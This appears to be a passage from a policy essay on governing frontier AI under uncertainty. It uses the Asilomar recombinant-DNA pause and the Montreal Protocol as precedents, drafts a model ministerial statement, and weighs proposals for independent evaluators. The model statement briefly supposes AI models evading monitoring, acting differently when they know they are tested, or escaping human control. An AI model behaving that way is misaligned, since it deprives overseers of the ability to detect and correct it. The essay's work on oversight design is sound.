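7. Set a review date, and say what happens if nobody holds the review. If permission to sell a product expires unless the regulator renews it, the manufacturer has a reason to want the review. If permission simply continues, as it did for leaded petrol after 1926, the manufacturer gains from every year of delay.

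A government could take all seven steps and then ban frontier models, license them or leave them alone.

### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result, called *recombinant DNA*, in bacteria. They usually used *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned an experiment with a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In 1971 a younger scientist telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed the part that would put the virus's genes into *E. coli*.

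Three years later Berg led a small group that asked laboratories everywhere to pause two kinds of experiment. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other used genes from animal viruses. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), scientists were to wait until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found a way to stop the new molecules spreading. The group also asked for an international meeting early in 1975 and a government advisory committee. The pause therefore began with a condition for ending it, a date for discussing it and a plan for oversight.

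About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975 and voted to resume most of the work under strict safeguards. A lone dissenter, Andrew Lewis, may have made those safeguards stricter. His panel, on animal viruses, first proposed fairly ordinary laboratory precautions, but he attached a page of his own. He wanted some experiments to wait until researchers had designed safer carriers for the genes. A day later the whole panel endorsed using weakened organisms as well as secure laboratories.

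The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, adopted the outcome as interim rules the day after the meeting and issued full guidelines in 1976. At a conference in 1977, experts dismissed the idea that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* might turn into a dangerous germ, but the rules stayed largely the same until the end of 1978.

The ethicist LeRoy Walters explains part of this delay in the foreword to a memoir by Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time. The 1976 guidelines contained no clear procedure for revising them, so a proposal to change them could look like an attempt to break them. The rules also restricted some of the experiments that could have measured the danger. Walters thinks research lost two or three years at most. Both men helped run the system and may judge it kindly. Still, the feared hazards never appeared, so this was probably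 a false alarm that did fairly little harm.

It was an unusually easy case. The people who raised the alarm were doing the experiments themselves, and they were few enough to meet in one chapel. Most of their money came from the government, which could cut the grants of anyone who broke the rules. Frontier AI companies get their money mainly from investors and customers, so governments cannot control them that way. Biologists could also reduce the danger by working with weakened bacteria. A weaker AI model is safer to study too, but the results may not hold for a stronger one.

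### The treaty on the ozone layer

The governments that agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, to control CFCs and other gases that destroy ozone, wrote regular reviews into the treaty. *Article 6*, as reproduced by the United Nations Environment Programme, requires them to reassess the controls at least every four years, beginning in 1990. They must also appoint expert panels at least a year before each assessment, so that the evidence is ready when they meet.

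The first review led governments to tighten the limits in 1990. UNEP's *Annex I* gives the panels' assessments as their reason. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, governments agreed that developed countries would phase out CFCs by 2000 and developing countries by 2010. They brought the timetable forward in 1992. Megumi Seki of the treaty's secretariat told Mongabay that this was a "step-by-step, not a cold-turkey approach".

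Later reviews found problems nobody had planned for. Some gases that replaced CFCs do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) reports that the 2022 assessment found that chemicals still used as raw materials in factories were escaping in larger amounts than expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

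All this depends on measurements that somebody has to pay for. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a warning from the World Meteorological Organization that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing. It also mentions an Antarctic ozone hole that was among the smallest in decades. Seven weeks later, ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reported that the long-term recovery was still on track despite that year's large hole. Without a continuous record, an official could cite whichever year suited their argument.

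CFCs were an easier problem than AI. By 1987 scientists knew the chemical mechanism, had measured the damage and had instruments to check whether the remedy worked. Manufacturers could sell substitutes. Governments could also tighten the limits on gases already covered without ratifying a new treaty. An AI law could similarly let a regulator adjust its rules.

The four-year cycle would be too slow for AI. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will grow nearly 800-fold between reviews. If reviews were every six months, it would slightly more than double between them.

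### A model statement on advanced AI

A minister could follow the seven steps in a short statement like the one below, which is for an imaginary country and uses invented numbers and dates. The left column contains the statement, and the right column lists the sign that each part is meant to avoid.

| Statement | Sign it answers |
|---|---|
| From 1 March, companies may release a new frontier model here only after independent evaluators have tested it. We are not banning the development of such models. | None (this is the decision) |
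| Our advisers think it very unlikely that today's models could escape human control. They are much less sure about the models of two years from now, and two of the nine think we are doing too little. We are publishing their advice and their disagreements today. | Reassurance beyond the advice |
| Evaluators gave the newest model 3,000 tasks and never saw it try to evade monitoring. They would probably have seen this if it happened in more than one task in 1,000. They could have missed it if it was rarer, or if the model knew it was being tested. | "No evidence" from a weak search |
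| We will review this decision by 1 September, or within 30 days if the testing institute finds that a model has evaded monitoring in ordinary use. We will relax the rule if two reviews in a row find that the tests reveal nothing companies had missed. If we miss a review, Parliament must vote on whether to keep the rule. | No arrangement for reopening |
| The institute will watch for such incidents, and its funding is fixed for five years. | The inquiry ended |
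| Some scientists think we exaggerate the danger, and others think we underestimate it. We have published our answers to the main arguments on both sides. | The messengers discredited |
| The institute reports to Parliament and not to the ministry that promotes the AI industry. It chooses the evaluators and can demand any company's test results. No company may punish an employee or evaluator for reporting a problem to it. | A judge dependent on those it judges |

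The government should mention the two dissenting advisers, even though a press officer would probably want to cut them because newspapers might put them in the headline. If the advisers turn out to be right, the public will at least have heard about the possibility from the government.

The trigger for an early review is the hardest part to write. A company could argue for weeks about whether its model had "evaded monitoring", so the published advice would have to define the phrase. A government that preferred a ban could keep most of the text, but would need to say more about what would lift the ban.

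### Who should produce the evidence?

The imaginary institute can choose evaluators and demand test results. The United States had nothing like it in late 2026. Companies were to hire their own auditors under the September accord. The June order was narrower, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that officials would use a classified measure of hacking ability to decide which models the order covered.

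In the Federation of American Scientists' October 2026 policy paper, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, Mingyan Liu examines a flaw in that order. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not rely on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that this would add time and cost, but considers it manageable because the centres already have the staff and secure buildings.

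The plan would reduce dependence on industry but not on government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, such a centre must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that supports it. Liu wants the Defense Department to choose the assessors, and the National Security Agency is part of that department. The centres would probably catch technical errors, but they might hesitate to embarrass their sponsor. They would also still check only how well models hack.

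Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh had proposed a broader plan in September, in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, assign them to companies and pay for their work with industry fees. An auditor has less reason to go easy on a company that can neither choose nor drop it. But the fees would be optional, so a company with something to hide could stay out. Garcia and Siegel Singh also expect recent Supreme Court decisions to make federal agencies less independent, which is a problem for a plan that relies on a federal body.

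The open letter's signatories want evaluators inside a company to have the same access as senior staff who do similar work, direct contact with the board and the right to publish. These terms are more precise than those in the European Union's code of practice, which, as Charnock and colleagues point out, calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Some signatories run testing organisations that would gain work from this, but the terms still look sound.

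People also disagree about who counts as independent. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their ties to effective altruism, a movement long interested in AI risk. Evaluators who depend on AI companies for work have a different conflict of interest. Using several evaluators with different backers is probably easier than finding one with no interests at all.

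Independent assessors still face a scientific problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what the assessors want to know. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also reports doubts about the state of the science.

The most promising arrangement seems to be for a public body to assign the auditors, as in the September proposal, and give them the access described in the letter. Federal research centres could check the classified work. A law would also have to require companies to take part.

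### How the procedure can fail

Permanent review can become a way to avoid acting, since officials can always commission another study. They are probably avoiding action if they keep moving the review date, or ask for more research without saying which result would change the decision. Delay can also keep unneeded restrictions in place, as it did with recombinant DNA after 1977. It helps if the decision stays in force during a review and the reviewers must end by confirming, tightening or loosening it.

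Openness can cause alarm. After Asilomar, local and national politicians drafted laws to control laboratory research, opponents asked courts to stop it, and the quarrel lasted about five years. But the scientists at the meeting had been only partly open. They admitted 16 journalists, who had to agree to publish nothing until it ended. They also did not formally discuss a letter from the group Science for the People, which wanted the public to take part in the decision. Nobody can know whether more openness would have calmed people or frightened them sooner.

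People are too alarmed when they avoid things that the advisers consider safe, or demand protection from a danger that no expert has described. Officials should then correct the particular misunderstanding and keep the caveats in their next statement. British ministers made the mistake of leaving caveats out of their statements about BSE.

Publishing everything could also help attackers. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) explains that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But secrecy has probably gone further than security requires if officials withhold their conclusions as well as their methods, or if nobody outside the agency can check them. Hickok objects that the June order did not even require an unclassified summary for Congress. News broke days later that the administration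 had asked the government's testing centre to stop publishing its assessments. The open letter would let companies remove sensitive details from evaluators' reports, but only temporarily. That is a good general rule, although instructions for making a pathogen should stay secret indefinitely.

The most likely failure is that everyone follows the procedure and nothing changes. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports on frontier models for the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. The reports contained 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had made public and attributed to the finding. They also looked for effects on policy from a wider group of 211 findings and found some for 40, but only one case involved binding action.

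Casper also signed the open letter and worked on the paper with Charnock, so the three sources are not fully independent. The figures may overstate the neglect, because a company can fix a problem without announcing it or crediting the tester. Outsiders cannot tell whether this has happened, so companies should have to answer each serious finding by a fixed date and let the tester check the result. Otherwise, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns, outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

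A simple way to test whether reviews are just a ritual is to ask officials which decisions the reviews have changed. Defenders of the Montreal Protocol can point to the tighter limits of 1990. If officials have reviewed their AI policy several times and cannot name any change, they may have got everything right the first time, but AI is changing so fast that it is more likely the reviews weren't careful.
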